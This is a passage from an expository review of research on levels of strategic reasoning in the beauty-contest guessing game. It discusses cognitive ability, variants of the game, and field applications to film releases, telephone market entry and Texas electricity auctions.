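However, there is good evidence that cognitive ability predicts play in the guessing game itself. *Higher cognitive ability is associated with lower entries in a p-beauty contest* (Burnham, Cesarini and colleagues, 2009; first circulated as *Billiards and Brains*) found that people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability guessed closer to the equilibrium. According to Georganas and colleagues, the test took 20 minutes and the low scorers' guesses averaged close to 50. Random guesses would also average about 50, so part of the link may come from people who did not understand the task.

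Gill and Prowse (2015), in *Cognitive ability, character skills, and learning to play equilibrium*, had 780 students play the game in groups of three for ten rounds, with p = 0.7 and a $6 prize per round. Beforehand, the students took a Raven test, the pattern-completion test that Bosch-Rosa and Meissner also used. Students with higher scores chose lower numbers, reached the equilibrium more often and earned more. Everyone knew whether the others in their group had scored in the top or bottom half. High scorers reasoned at a higher level on average when their opponents were also high scorers, while low scorers did not respond to this information.

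Cognitive ability may matter most when the game is new. In *On Cognitive Ability And Learning In A Beauty Contest*, a study of 166 undergraduates in Florida, those with higher Cognitive Reflection scores guessed significantly lower in the first round. In later rounds, learning from the results mattered more than the score.

The link also appears in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game very different from guessing numbers. Each player does better by defecting in any one round, but both do better if they keep cooperating. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) had 394 students playing this game choose from ten complete plans, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, and state how common they thought each plan was. The stated beliefs help distinguish the levels because players at level 1 and level 2 may both choose to defect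 throughout.

Among students who fitted just one of these levels, those with cognitive ability one standard deviation higher were nine percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Experience had a larger effect. Students were 22 points more likely to be at level 2 in the last of 25 repeated games than in the first. A level that rises this much within one session is unlikely to be a fixed trait, even if it is linked to ability.

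Personality predicts little about a person's level. Gill and Rosokha found no consistent effect of trust, caution, kindness or manipulativeness, and some evidence that anxious students were more often at level 2. They note that Gill and Prowse's earlier data suggest the opposite, with higher levels among people who scored high on a factor combining agreeableness and emotional stability.

### Slow thinkers and long pauses

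Gill and Prowse (2022), in *Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking*, examined how long the same 780 students had taken over each choice. Students who took longer on average won more rounds and chose lower numbers. But when a student took longer than she normally did in a given situation, such as after losing with the highest number, she won less often and earned less. She was also more likely to raise her number and less likely to choose 0.

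People who think longer on average tend to do better, but the same person tends to do worse on choices that take them longer than usual. An unusually long pause may be a sign of confusion. Neither the Raven score nor personality predicted average thinking time, which suggests that the more able students did better for some reason other than taking more time.

### How ability can matter when levels don't transfer

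These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a weak link between ability and levels produces almost no link between levels in different games. If ability has a correlation of r with the level in each of two games, and the levels have nothing else in common, the correlation between the levels is r × r. Gill and Rosokha's nine percentage points correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.2, which would give 0.04 between games. Among 116 students, chance routinely produces correlations of 0.09 in either direction, so the Ohio experiment could not have detected this. It could also easily have missed a correlation of 0.2 between a quiz and a level.

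Other things that determine a person's level, such as how well she understood the instructions and what she expects of her opponents, can change from game to game. Cerigioni (2021) compares the same people's results across several games and warns that the game itself can distort researchers' estimates of depth of reasoning.

If expectations are a large part of the problem, levels should be steadier when everybody expects the same thing. *Measuring higher-order rationality with belief control* reports a test of this with 293 students in Taiwan. They played guessing games against one opponent and four-player "ring games", in which each player's payoff depends on her own choice and the next player's. The last player has a dominant choice, and the others have to reason back from it. In one condition the students' opponents were computers they knew to be fully rational, and in the other they were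 people, represented by choices that students had made earlier.

When students played against computers, 38 percent showed the same depth of reasoning in both families of games, and the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the two depths were unrelated. They could not reject it when students played against people. Each correct answer on the Cognitive Reflection Test predicted about half a level more depth in the guessing games, and this relationship was somewhat stronger against computers.

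Most of this stability came from students at the two ends of the scale. Those who took one step in the ring games mostly took one step in the guessing games, and most of those who fully solved the ring games also solved the guessing games. Most of those who took two steps in the ring games took only one in the guessing games, and nobody took exactly three in both. People who can solve such games, or can barely start on them, may therefore show much the same level from one game to the next. The levels in between, which the guessing game is supposed to tell apart, vary between games even when beliefs are controlled.

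## What the game leaves out of real strategic decisions

In ring games, undercutting games and guessing games, the experimenter tells the players who is taking part, what they can choose and how they will be paid. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to find these things out for themselves, so critics often argue that the beauty-contest game leaves out too much to represent strategic decisions in general.

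### The argument from thinness

Suppose a baker hears that a second bakery will open across the street, and has to decide whether to cut her prices. Her decision depends on who the newcomer is, because a chain can survive a year of losses and a family business may not. It also depends on whether the newcomer wants a quick profit or her regular customers. The newcomer may have options the baker hasn't thought of, such as supplying restaurants, and may or may not know that her lease ends in spring. Once she has a view on these things, she can ask how the other bakery will react to her prices and what it expects her to do.

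The criticism can be put as an argument in three steps:

1. A real strategic decision includes working out who the other players are, what they want, what everybody can do and what each of them knows.
2. The instructions of the guessing game settle all of this in advance.
3. A guess therefore samples only the part that is left, which is predicting the others' choices and responding to them.

The first premise is true of most strategic decisions but not all. Bidders in a sealed-bid auction get the rules in writing, and chess players know each other's options and aims completely. Working out the situation is usually a large part of a strategic decision, but a decision can be strategic without it.

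The second premise is right about the options and the prize but only partly right about the players. Nobody told Nagel's students how well the others could reason, and Agranov and colleagues greatly changed some people's guesses just by changing their opponents. The instructions also don't determine what players want, since some name 100 to spoil the round. People who have read the rules may still miss what follows from them, as most first-time players do in the two-player game.

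The conclusion is therefore too strong, because a guess also depends on how well a player understands the rules and judges other people. But the baker has to do much more than that.

Leaving these features out makes guesses a poor guide to real decisions only if people reason about each other differently when the features are present. Experimenters have added several of them back to the game, so we can check whether people do.

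### A range without a middle

The range from 0 to 100 gives players a starting point that many real decisions lack. Profits and inflation rates can be negative, and they have no fixed maximum. In *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games*, Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel (2019) let 40 students in Pittsburgh choose any number, including negative ones, in a game with p = 2/3.

The mean first guess was about 14, compared with 36.7 in Nagel's original sessions. Fifty-five percent of the students chose a number from 0 to 10, compared with fewer than 10 percent of Nagel's players. Nobody chose a negative number.

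The Pittsburgh students may not have reasoned further. Without an upper limit, players have no highest guesses to eliminate, and 50 is no longer the midpoint. The obvious starting number is now 0, and two-thirds of 0 is 0, so players who start there give the same answer however many steps they take. A guess of 0 in this version can come from someone who solved the game or from someone who hardly thought about it. The spread of reasoning levels in the usual version therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choice of range.

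The two groups also played under slightly different rules. Benhabib and colleagues paid each student by distance from the target and left a player's own number out of the average. In earlier experiments they cite, paying by distance did not change behaviour, so the missing range is the most likely reason for the gap.

### Private information

In the usual game everybody knows exactly the same things. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009), in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, compared this situation with one in which each player knows something the others don't. Sixty students in North Carolina played investors who had to decide how much to put into a project of unknown quality. A student's points in each round were

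2000 − (1 − r)(a − q)² − r(a − λm)²,

with a minimum of zero. Here a is the student's own investment, q is the quality of the project and m is the average investment of the three others in the group. In most sessions λ was ½, so students had to match half of that average. The weight r sets how much matching the others matters compared with judging the project correctly. With r close to 1, the task is nearly a guessing game with p = ½, except that everybody earns something.

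Students saw two equally reliable signals of the project's quality, so their best estimate was the midpoint. Suppose the signals are 0 and 100 and r is 0.95. A level-1 student expects the others to invest 50 on average and so invests 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × ½ × 50, or about 26. A level-2 student expects an average of 26 and invests about 15, a level-3 student invests about 10, and in equilibrium everybody invests about 5.

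This works if everybody has seen both signals. If the 100 is private, a level-1 student has to estimate what the others saw. She expects their private signals to average 50, so their estimates should average 25, and she invests 14. She reasons through the same number of steps as before, but each step now includes an estimate of other people's evidence.

Shapiro and colleagues counted how often a student's choices over five rounds stayed close to one level or to the equilibrium:

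| Weight on matching the others (r) | Both signals public | One signal private |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5–6% | 5–8% |
| 0.80 | 64–65% | 8–12% |
| 0.95 | 86–91% | 19–21% |

The level-k model describes nearly everybody when signals are public and players have a strong reason to match the others. When one signal is private, it describes about a fifth of the choices, even counting students who wrongly assumed that everyone had seen the same private signal. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that people switch to some other rule of thumb when they can't easily imagine what the others are looking at, but they don't say what that rule is.

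The top row of the table is weaker evidence about strategic reasoning. With r = 0.15 and public signals, every level and the equilibrium lie between 46 and 50 on the same scale, so a student only had to invest near the midpoint to match one of them. Few did, which suggests that the others were gambling on the project's quality or had misunderstood the signals. The sessions were also small, with 11 to 19 students each, but the gap between public and private signals in the bottom row is too large to be explained by a few unusual students.

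Private information doesn't always make play more erratic, however. In another part of their experiment, Benhabib and colleagues gave each student a private number drawn from a bell curve around 0 and added it to that student's target. In equilibrium, everybody names their own private number. This was the most common choice, though only 14 to 18 percent of choices matched the number almost exactly. When students played this version first, they earned more than 80 percent of the possible points on average, compared with 56 percent in the 2/3 game without private information.

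Students could earn this much without much reasoning about others. The private numbers had a variance of 10, and students lost points equal to the square of their distance from the target. A student who ignored her number and always said 0 would have lost about 10 of the 100 points per round if the others averaged about 0. In a harder version, where students saw only a blend of their own number and a number shared by everyone, the most common choice was to ignore the blend and say 0.

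Private information made behaviour less like level-k reasoning in one experiment and moved it towards equilibrium in the other. The difference seems to depend on whether the signals suggest an easy answer that is also a good one. The usual game contains no such signals, so we can't learn from it how people will use them.

### Guesses that move against the average

When p is positive, a player who expects the others to name higher numbers should name a higher number too. Many real choices work the other way. A driver wants the road that others avoid, and a firm may want to produce less when its rivals produce more.

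*The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games* (Hanaki, Sutan and Willinger, 2016) compared two guessing games with 1,153 students at a French business school. The target was 20 plus two-thirds of the other players' average in one game, and 100 minus two-thirds of that average in the other. In both games the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 60, so any difference in behaviour must come from whether a player should guess higher or lower when the others guess higher.

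This table compares how far the typical guess was from the equilibrium of 60 in the two games, for groups of different sizes. A ratio of 2 means that guesses were twice as far from equilibrium in the game where they should move with the average as in the other game.

| Players in the group | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 60, moving with the average ÷ moving against it | 0.97 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.74 | 2.88 | 3.00 | 2.21 |

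The direction made no significant difference in groups of up to four players, but it made a large difference in groups of five or more. Hanaki and colleagues had expected the difference to appear with three players.

The simple level-k model can't explain this, because it puts each level equally far from 60 in both games. Level 1 chooses 53.3 in the first game and 66.7 in the second, and level 2 chooses 55.6 in both. The cognitive hierarchy model does better because its level-2 player expects to face both level-0 and level-1 players. With τ = 2, she chooses 54.8 in the first game, where both groups are below 60 and their errors add up. She chooses 59.3 in the second, where one group is below 60 and the other above it, so their errors largely cancel. This may also be why group size matters, since a player with only one opponent can't rely on opposite errors to cancel.

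The usual game, with p = 2/3, is therefore a setting where people are less likely to play the equilibrium. The same people look more rational when the best guess falls as the average rises and the group is large enough, even though they are no better at reasoning about each other.

### Targets that one person can move

Each player's number counts equally toward the average. In a real market or negotiation, one stubborn person can sometimes decide the outcome, while in other settings a few odd choices hardly affect it. *On the Robustness of Behaviour in Experimental 'Beauty Contest' Games* (Duffy and Nagel, 1997) compares games in which the target is half of the mean, half of the median or half of the highest number. In all three, the equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

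Most groups played four rounds, but one group per game played ten. Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko (2024), in *Individual evolutionary learning in repeated beauty contest games*, give the median guesses at the start and end of these longer sessions:

| The target is half of the | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 19 | 0 |
| Mean | 30 | 0.16 |
| Highest number | 40 | 20 |

When the target is a fraction of the highest guess, a single player who keeps guessing high keeps the target up for everybody. Most of the other players found in the early rounds that they had guessed too low, and then guessed higher relative to the previous round's maximum. By the usual count of reasoning steps, they were reasoning less deeply over time, although they were reacting sensibly to what they saw. In the ten-round median game, where outliers have little effect, Duffy and Nagel found some evidence that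 players took more steps in the later rounds.

Each game had only one long session, so the exact paths may depend heavily on who played. But in the shorter sessions too, guesses fell towards 0 fastest in the median game and slowest in the maximum game. Duffy and Nagel note that people who can reason further may hold back because they expect a few very high guesses. How deeply a group appears to reason therefore depends on how much one careless member can affect the target.

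### Two numbers at once

The baker has to set opening hours and choose her products as well as prices, and each decision affects the others. In *Planar Beauty Contests* (Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko, 2019), groups of ten named two numbers between 0 and 100 in each of 15 rounds. They earned more the closer they came to both targets. In one version the targets were

first target = 30 + ⅔ × average first number

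second target = 35 − ½ × average first number + 3⁄2 × average second number.

The first target is that of an ordinary guessing game with a constant added. The second target depends on both averages. Four versions of the game used different multipliers but had the same equilibrium, 90 for the first number and 20 for the second.

| Multiplier on the first number's own average | Multiplier on the second number's own average | Where the groups ended up |
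|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −1/2 | Near 90 and 20 |
| 2/3 | −3/2 | Near 90 and 20 |
| 2/3 | 3/2 | First number near 90, second near 100 |
| 3/2 | −3/2 | First number near 0, second near 38 |

The second row is a problem for a model in which everybody reasons at the same level, because the groups settled down. If all players responded to the last average with a multiplier of −3/2, an average 10 too high would be followed by one 15 too low and then one 22.5 too high, and the swings would keep growing until the guesses hit the limits of the range.

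Anufriev and colleagues show that a mixture of levels 0 and 1 explains all four outcomes if level 0 is redefined as repeating the last average. Suppose half of the players do this and the other half respond to that average. With a multiplier of −3/2, an error of +10 becomes +5 from the first half and −7.5 from the second, so it shrinks to −2.5. With a multiplier of +3/2, it grows to 12.5, and the group moves away from the equilibrium. A one-number game with p below 1 settles down under either model, so an experimenter who ran only that game could not have distinguished the two models.

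First-round choices in a two-number game add to the doubts about whether a player's level of reasoning is a personal trait. Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko (2021), in *Learning in Two-Dimensional Beauty Contest Games*, found that many players chose 50 for both numbers, and that choices for the second number showed less reasoning than choices for the first. Some people applied level 0 or level 1 to both numbers, and a few found the equilibrium for both. At other levels, a person's two guesses, made in the same minute, showed no consistency. The second target needs more arithmetic, so players may have chosen to focus on the easier one. Many real decisions depend partly on how people divide their attention, but a game with one number doesn't require them to divide it.

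### Allies, reputations and shared gains

Players in the usual game can't talk to each other. Team-mates in Burchardi and Penczynski's experiments could exchange messages, but they wanted the same thing. Letting rivals talk would change the game much more. If ten of fifteen players in a later round with p = 2/3 were likely to say about 20, the other five could agree that four of them would say 100 and the fifth 28. The average would be about 41.9 and the target about 27.9, so the fifth player would win. The winner would then hold the whole prize, and the other four would have to hope for their share. Promises and broken promises of this kind are a large part of bargaining and politics.

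The usual game also gives players no way to build a reputation. A bakery that once fought a long price war may scare off the next competitor. Nagel's players saw past guesses without names, so they could learn that somebody had guessed low, but not who, and a player who had guessed 5 three times gained no reputation for it.

Players in the usual game also have equal influence on the average and stand to win the same prize. Güth, Kocher and Sutter (2002), in *Experimental 'beauty contests' with homogeneous and heterogeneous players*, found that groups of identical players moved toward the equilibrium faster and got closer to it than groups that mixed different types. Most real competitors are unequal, so the usual game probably makes reaching equilibrium look easier than it is.

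The game also leaves out payoffs that vary by degree and gains that players can share, but these omissions appear to matter less for the guesses themselves. Paying everyone according to how close they come to the target adds both. With the payments that Benhabib and colleagues used, everyone earns the maximum if all guess 0, and they calculate that Nagel's students would have earned 35 percent of the maximum on average. Earlier experiments they cite suggest that people guess much the same when everyone is paid this way as when only the winner is paid.

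The distance rule restores shared gains only in their easiest form, where what is best for the group is also best for each player who expects the others to go along. Two bakeries that would both earn more by keeping prices high face a harder problem, because each is tempted to undercut the other. The guessing game can't show how people handle that temptation as long as its payments keep 0 as everybody's best outcome.

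### Selling shares before a crash

Ho, Camerer and Weigelt compare the game to selling shares just before a crash. An investor wants to hold on while the price rises but sell slightly before everyone else. On this view, the selling date is like the number a player chooses, and the market is a beauty contest with p below 1.

The comparison keeps the game's incentive to be slightly ahead of the others. If most investors plan to sell on day 30, each does better by selling a bit earlier. If they expect one another to do that, each does better by selling earlier still, and the reasoning ends with everybody selling today. As in Keynes's contest, the best choice depends on what other people will do, whatever one thinks of the shares.

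Most other features of the decision are missing:

| | Guessing game | Selling before a crash |
|---|---|---|
| What people see before choosing | Nothing of the others' current choices | Prices, which move as others sell |
| Influence of each person | Equal | Depends on how many shares they hold |
| Information | The same for everybody | Some have news that others lack |
| Reward | A fixed prize for the closest number | Depends on the price on the day of sale |

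The difference in rewards changes the decision most. In a guessing game with a target of 39, a guess of 41 beats a guess of 20 because it is closer. But suppose a share bought today for 100 rises by 1 a day and drops to 70 on day 40. The best day to sell is day 39, for a gain of 39. Selling on day 20 still gains 20, while selling on day 41 loses 30.

Waiting also earns money in the market, but it earns nothing in the game. On day 20 the share is worth 120. Holding it for one more day gains 1 if there is no crash and loses 50 if there is one. An investor who cares only about the average result should hold as long as she thinks the chance of a crash tomorrow is below 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. She can be right to hold even if she fully understands why everybody might rush to sell. Her decision depends on the daily gain and the size of the fall, and the guessing game has no equivalent of either.

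Investors can also see prices, so they can watch for signs of selling and react instead of committing to a date in advance. Large shareholders have less freedom to do this, because their own sales push the price down and alert others. Shapiro and colleagues tested the effect of private news in an experiment where students played investors. When one signal was private, most of the students stopped following any recognisable level of reasoning.

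Some experiments come closer to a market. In the forecasting tasks that Hanaki and colleagues describe, people repeatedly predict the price of an asset, knowing that their predictions determine the price but not knowing the formula. When higher forecasts lead to higher prices, the price often swings widely in a way that resembles bubbles and crashes. In Nagel's sessions with p below 1, by contrast, guesses mostly fell steadily towards 0. Hanaki and colleagues regard the forecasting tasks as repeated beauty contests with some noise and an undisclosed target rule, so tasks with the same basic structure can produce quite different behaviour over time. The missing formula may not be the main cause, because the tasks also differ from Nagel's in other ways, such as how strongly the target follows the average.

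The analogy is therefore a fair description of one motive investors have, but it gives no reason to expect that someone who guesses 22 in a classroom will sell earlier or make more money than someone who guesses 33.

### The case for a thin game

Economists who use the game can reply that they left these things out on purpose. *Bounded Rationality in Keynesian Beauty Contests* (Nagel, Mauersberger and Bühren, 2019), a talk to central bankers, summed up Keynes's comparison as a move "from complexity to simplicity". If the baker cuts her prices, an observer can't tell whether she expects the newcomer to cut theirs, has misjudged her costs or simply enjoys the rivalry. The guessing game rules out many such explanations, and its multiplier lets an experimenter see part of a thought process that is normally hidden.

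The fixed prize makes players' motives easier to identify. In a game where cooperation makes everybody richer, a cooperative choice may come from kindness, a wish to do well as a group, or a calculation about how others will respond. In the guessing game, the total prize is the same whatever the players do, so nobody can raise the group's earnings by guessing high. Hanaki and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for using the game.

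A simple game is also the best place to study complications, because researchers can add one feature and see what changes. Hanaki and colleagues kept the equilibrium, the range and the prize the same, so they could trace a change in behaviour to the direction of the best guess. Two real industries would have differed in dozens of other ways. On this view, the experiments with signals, medians and second numbers show how useful the game's simplicity is.

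Benhabib and colleagues point out that the game shares its structure with a large class of economic models, in which the best response depends on the average of what others do. These include models of competing producers, auctions, asset prices and inflation. A finding about how people respond to an average may be useful to economists who work on any of these.

This is a good defence, but it overstates the isolation. Müller and Schwieren (2011) tracked players' eye movements to see which numbers they considered, and concluded that some guesses that look like level 1 or level 2 may come from sophisticated players allowing for other people's limits. The fixed prize also doesn't remove every unwanted motive, since it may provoke the spoiler guesses described earlier.

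A game with few features isn't necessarily easy, and the guessing game with p = 2/3 seems to be fairly hard. People came closer to equilibrium when the range had no limits, when they had a private number to follow, and, in groups of five or more, when the best guess fell as the average rose. People who fail at the simple game therefore won't necessarily do even worse at complicated ones.

Because the game isolates how people reason about each other, researchers can use it to test the claim that people who know the rules will go straight to the equilibrium. A clear failure in one game is enough to refute that claim, whatever the game lacks. Researchers can also use the game to compare models of this reasoning and to measure the effect of a single rule change. These uses don't require a guess to resemble a business decision.

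The defence does not support using a guess to predict what an investor or a firm will do, or to measure strategic ability in general. In these cases, the features that the experimenter removed are part of what the guess is supposed to predict or measure. Anyone who uses a guess this way needs separate evidence that people who guess well also judge rivals, news and promises well.

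## Whether levels of reasoning explain decisions outside the laboratory

A baker may reason a step or two about what a rival bakery will do and then stop, even though nobody gives her a multiplier as in the guessing game. Economists have used this idea from the game to explain the decisions of film studios, telephone companies and power generators, and the behaviour of whole economies. The idea could be right about them even if guessing 22 in the game is no evidence of business skill.

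Levels of reasoning are harder to test outside the laboratory, because researchers rarely know the payoffs in a real market. A firm that charges a high price may expect its rivals to do the same, or it may have high costs. Few markets have an obvious level 0 either. A researcher who can choose both the payoffs and level 0 can make the levels fit almost any behaviour, so a good fit is weak evidence unless the same levels also predict new observations.

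### A lottery that is almost a laboratory game

A Swedish gambling company offered a game that avoids most of these problems. Each player picks a positive whole number, and the lowest number picked by only one player wins. In *Testing Game Theory in the Field*, Östling, Wang and colleagues (2011) compared the company's data with results from a smaller laboratory version.

With two players and the numbers 1 and 2, picking 1 is never worse than picking 2, much as 0 is the safe choice in the two-player guessing game. With many players, 1 wins only if nobody else has the same idea, so in equilibrium people have to spread out. Östling and colleagues assume that the number of players varies according to a Poisson distribution. Let m₁ be the average number of people who pick 1, and m₂ the average number who pick 2. Someone who picks 1 wins if nobody else does, which has probability e^(−m₁). Someone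 who picks 2 wins if nobody else picks 2 and the number 1 does not have exactly one taker, which has probability e^(−m₂) × (1 − m₁e^(−m₁)). In equilibrium both choices must be equally good, so

e^(m₂) = e^(m₁) − m₁,

and the same rule links each number to the next. If about 6.4 people play on average, 2.0 of them pick 1, 1.7 pick 2, 1.3 pick 3, 0.9 pick 4, 0.4 pick 5 and 0.1 pick 6.

Hardly anyone who buys a lottery ticket works out the equilibrium. Wang and Östling report in *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games*, an earlier version of the study, that players at first picked very low and very high numbers too often and avoided round ones. Over time they came surprisingly close to the equilibrium. The patterns were similar in the field and the laboratory.

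A cognitive hierarchy with some random error accounts for the main early mistakes. If level-0 players pick at random from a wide range, they choose high numbers too often. Level-1 players expect few others to pick low numbers, so they choose low numbers too often. Steps of reasoning don't explain why people avoid round numbers, though, because a level-0 player who picks at random is as likely to choose 100 as 101.

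The lottery's rules fix the prize and the options, so the researchers had to assume less than they would in a study of a market. The lottery is good evidence that the laboratory patterns aren't limited to students in a classroom. But the game is almost as simple as Nagel's, so it doesn't show whether the patterns hold in a more complex setting.

### Films that studios hide from critics

Studios usually show a film to critics before its release. When they don't, the industry calls it a cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, asked whether moviegoers realise that a film without reviews is probably bad. They used all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas from 2000 to 2009.

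In theory, studios should almost never open a film cold, without showing it to critics first. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 100 and studios hide every film below 50 from critics. Moviegoers who know this expect a hidden film to have a quality of 25, so a studio with a film of quality 40 does better to show it. If only films below 25 stay hidden, moviegoers expect 12.5, and so on until only the worst film is hidden. The sequence 50, 25, 12.5 is the same as in the guessing game with p = 1/2.

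Brown and colleagues assume that a level-0 moviegoer expects a hidden film's quality to be average, at 50, and that a level-1 moviegoer expects 25. Higher levels respond to a mixture of the lower ones, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. Moviegoers who stop at a low level overestimate hidden films, so a bad film should earn more if the studio hides it.

Hidden films did earn more than reviewed films with similar ratings, budgets and advertising, but the difference was much larger in the later years:

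| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of films opened cold | 6% | 18% |
| Extra opening-weekend revenue | 5.9% | 30.1% |
| Extra revenue predicted by the equilibrium model | −10.1% | −7.5% |
| Extra revenue predicted by the cognitive hierarchy | 10.5% | 17.7% |
| Moviegoers' estimated average steps | 1.6 | 0 |
| Studios' estimated average steps | 100 | 5.0 |

The equilibrium model predicts the wrong sign because its moviegoers expect every hidden film to be the worst possible. Brown and colleagues also point out that their estimate of 1.6 steps is close to the usual laboratory estimate, but this is weak evidence because the standard error is 9.9 steps, which makes the data compatible with almost any value. The studios' estimate of 100 is the highest value the researchers allowed.

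The later period is a bigger problem for the theory. With 1.6 steps, moviegoers would expect a hidden film to have a quality of about 25. The hidden films of 2006–2009 averaged 24.5, so a level taken from the laboratory would have predicted almost no extra revenue. Setting the level to 0, which assumes that moviegoers infer nothing, raises the prediction to 17.7 percent. That is still well below 30.1 percent, so something else probably contributes to the effect.

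Studios may withhold particular kinds of films from critics, such as those with a misleadingly good trailer. Brown and colleagues checked whether withheld films with unusually large marketing budgets did especially well, but these films did worse. The researchers concede that they can't rule out every unobserved difference of this kind or show that cold opening causes the extra revenue.

Many moviegoers may also not know that a film has no reviews. A moviegoer who doesn't know this has nothing to reason about, so she isn't stopping early in a chain of reasoning about the studio. A companion article, *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012), compares several such explanations. It argues that ignorance of reviews is unlikely to explain all the findings, including fan ratings about half a point lower on a ten-point scale for hidden films than for comparable reviewed ones.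 But we would also expect disappointed fans if people bought tickets without looking for reviews.

### Choosing which cities to enter

A 1996 law opened local telephone service in the United States to competition. Goldfarb and Xiao (2010), in *Who thinks about the competition?*, studied which of 234 mid-sized cities the new companies had entered by 1998. On average, about 25 companies were licensed to operate in a city, but only two operated there.

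Companies prefer to enter cities that their rivals will avoid. Goldfarb and Xiao assume that a level-0 company ignores its rivals and enters any city that would be profitable without them. A level-1 company expects all its rivals to do this, so it tends to stay out. Companies at higher levels expect their rivals to be a mixture of lower levels, and their tendency to enter falls somewhere in between. So if otherwise similar companies behave very differently in the same city, Goldfarb and Xiao use the model to infer that many of them are at levels 0 and 1.

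The average was 2.6 steps, with 7.5 percent of companies at level 0 and 19.4 percent at level 1. Managers with more experience had higher estimated levels, and so did those with a degree in economics or business, especially if they had little experience. Companies with higher estimated levels in 1998 were more likely to still be in business in 2002, by which time more than half of all the companies had disappeared.

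Nobody observed what a company would have earned in each city, so Goldfarb and Xiao had to infer profits, how much each extra competitor reduced them, and the levels of reasoning from the same entry decisions. They note that a small effect of competition combined with high levels can produce the same average rate of entry as a large effect combined with low levels. They can distinguish the two only by using the model to interpret differences between companies.

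The link with managers also depends on the assumption that experience and education help a manager predict rivals but not control costs or judge demand. Goldfarb and Xiao support this by showing that these characteristics did not predict survival among companies that had entered a city. But an experienced manager might know more people in the industry and hear about rivals' plans, which would also lead her to cities with fewer rivals. Goldfarb and Xiao say they can't reject this explanation and have no direct statistical test of their model against Nash equilibrium.

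The results also changed between versions of the study. Goldfarb and Xiao found no sign in an earlier version that university quality mattered, but in the 2010 version, managers from the most selective universities had levels of reasoning about 7 percent higher.

By 2002 the estimated average had risen to 4.35 steps of reasoning. Companies may have learned, or the weaker ones may have left the market. By then they could also see where their rivals were operating, so they didn't have to reason about where those rivals would go.

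### Bidding to supply electricity

Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem of unknown payoffs in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* by studying a market where they could measure costs. In Texas, power companies plan most of their production a day ahead and then trade the remaining 2 to 5 percent in hourly auctions. The researchers knew which plants were running, how efficiently each one burned fuel and what the fuel cost. They also had every company's bids, so they could calculate the most profitable bid in each auction and compare it with the company's actual bid.

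They studied 99 auctions between August 2002 and January 2003 and applied the cognitive hierarchy model to 12 companies that owned two-thirds of the state's capacity. The largest companies bid close to the best response, but many smaller ones asked such high prices that their plants stood idle. In one auction, a small company with nearly 400 megawatts to spare offered only 35. Reliant, the largest seller in the auctions, was the only company to earn more than half of what it could have gained by trading well.

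In the model, a level-0 company trades only enough to meet its existing contracts, whatever the price. A level-1 company expects all its rivals to be level-0. It asks high prices because it expects to lose few sales to rivals that won't sell more when the price goes up. Companies at higher levels expect more competition and offer more power at lower prices. Hortaçsu and colleagues found that larger companies had higher levels, and that managers' education also mattered, though less.

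They tested several other explanations. Costs of changing output quickly should have held back companies with slow plants, but the small companies' plants were, if anything, slightly more flexible. Collusion is implausible because many small companies sold nothing beyond their contracts, so the large ones would have had to pay them secretly. The information was not hard to get either, since the grid operator published the combined bids after two days. Every company except the largest would have earned more by responding to the bids from three days earlier.

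Small companies may still have known they could do better but decided it wasn't worth the trouble. An earlier study of the same market, Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), found that the size of the stakes affected companies' willingness and ability to take part. The later study estimates that good bidding would have earned each company between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than staying out, enough to pay for a trading desk. Those figures are rough because they extend the results from 99 early-evening auctions to every hour of the year. Even if they are right, the model assigns a low level both to a company that never hired a trader and to one whose trader reasons only one step, though the two aren't quite the same.

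A company's low level of reasoning also affects others, because when it bids too high for its cheap plant to be chosen, a more expensive plant has to run instead. Hortaçsu and colleagues calculate that raising the low-level companies to the middle level would make the market 9 to 16 percent more efficient. In their simulations, a large high-level company can also improve efficiency by taking over a small low-level one, although the merger reduces competition. If the small companies' bids came from something other than shallow reasoning, such as a lack of interest, the gains from a takeover would depend on whether the new owner changed that.

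### Fitting and predicting

The three studies of firms made different assumptions about payoffs and level 0, and found different effects of experience:

| Study | Payoffs | Level 0 | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Estimated from ticket sales and studios' decisions | Thinks a hidden film is average | Studios hid more films, while moviegoers seemed to become more naive |
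| Goldfarb and Xiao | Inferred from entry decisions | Ignores competitors | Estimated levels rose, for several possible reasons |
| Hortaçsu and colleagues | Calculated from measured costs and bids | Trades only to meet contracts | Little sign of learning |

The researchers chose each level 0 to suit its own market. Brown and colleagues dropped the usual laboratory assumption of random choice because people who went to films at random would have bought far too many tickets. They admit that it is "not ideal to have special ad hoc assumptions for different games". For the Texas market, researchers based level 0 partly on the bids of the companies that earned least.

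Even after a researcher has chosen level 0, the levels can still fail to predict new behaviour. The Texas study offers the best test. A nuclear plant shut down for two months during the study period, which made demand harder to meet and gave companies a reason to change their bids. Companies with high estimated levels responded, while those with low levels did not. When Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated the levels without data from the shutdown, their model predicted profits during the shutdown better than a model in which every company makes the best response.

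This is real prediction, but the comparison was fairly easy because everybody already knew that most of these companies did not make the best response. A harder test would be to compare the model with one in which each company keeps its old bidding habits. The high-level companies did change their bids, which counts against pure habit, but for the low-level companies the two models would be hard to tell apart.

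The telephone study predicts which companies survive rather than what anyone will do. It estimates a manager's level of reasoning from characteristics such as the manager's experience and the company's age, which may help a company survive for many other reasons. Goldfarb and Xiao controlled for some of these, including the company's age and size.

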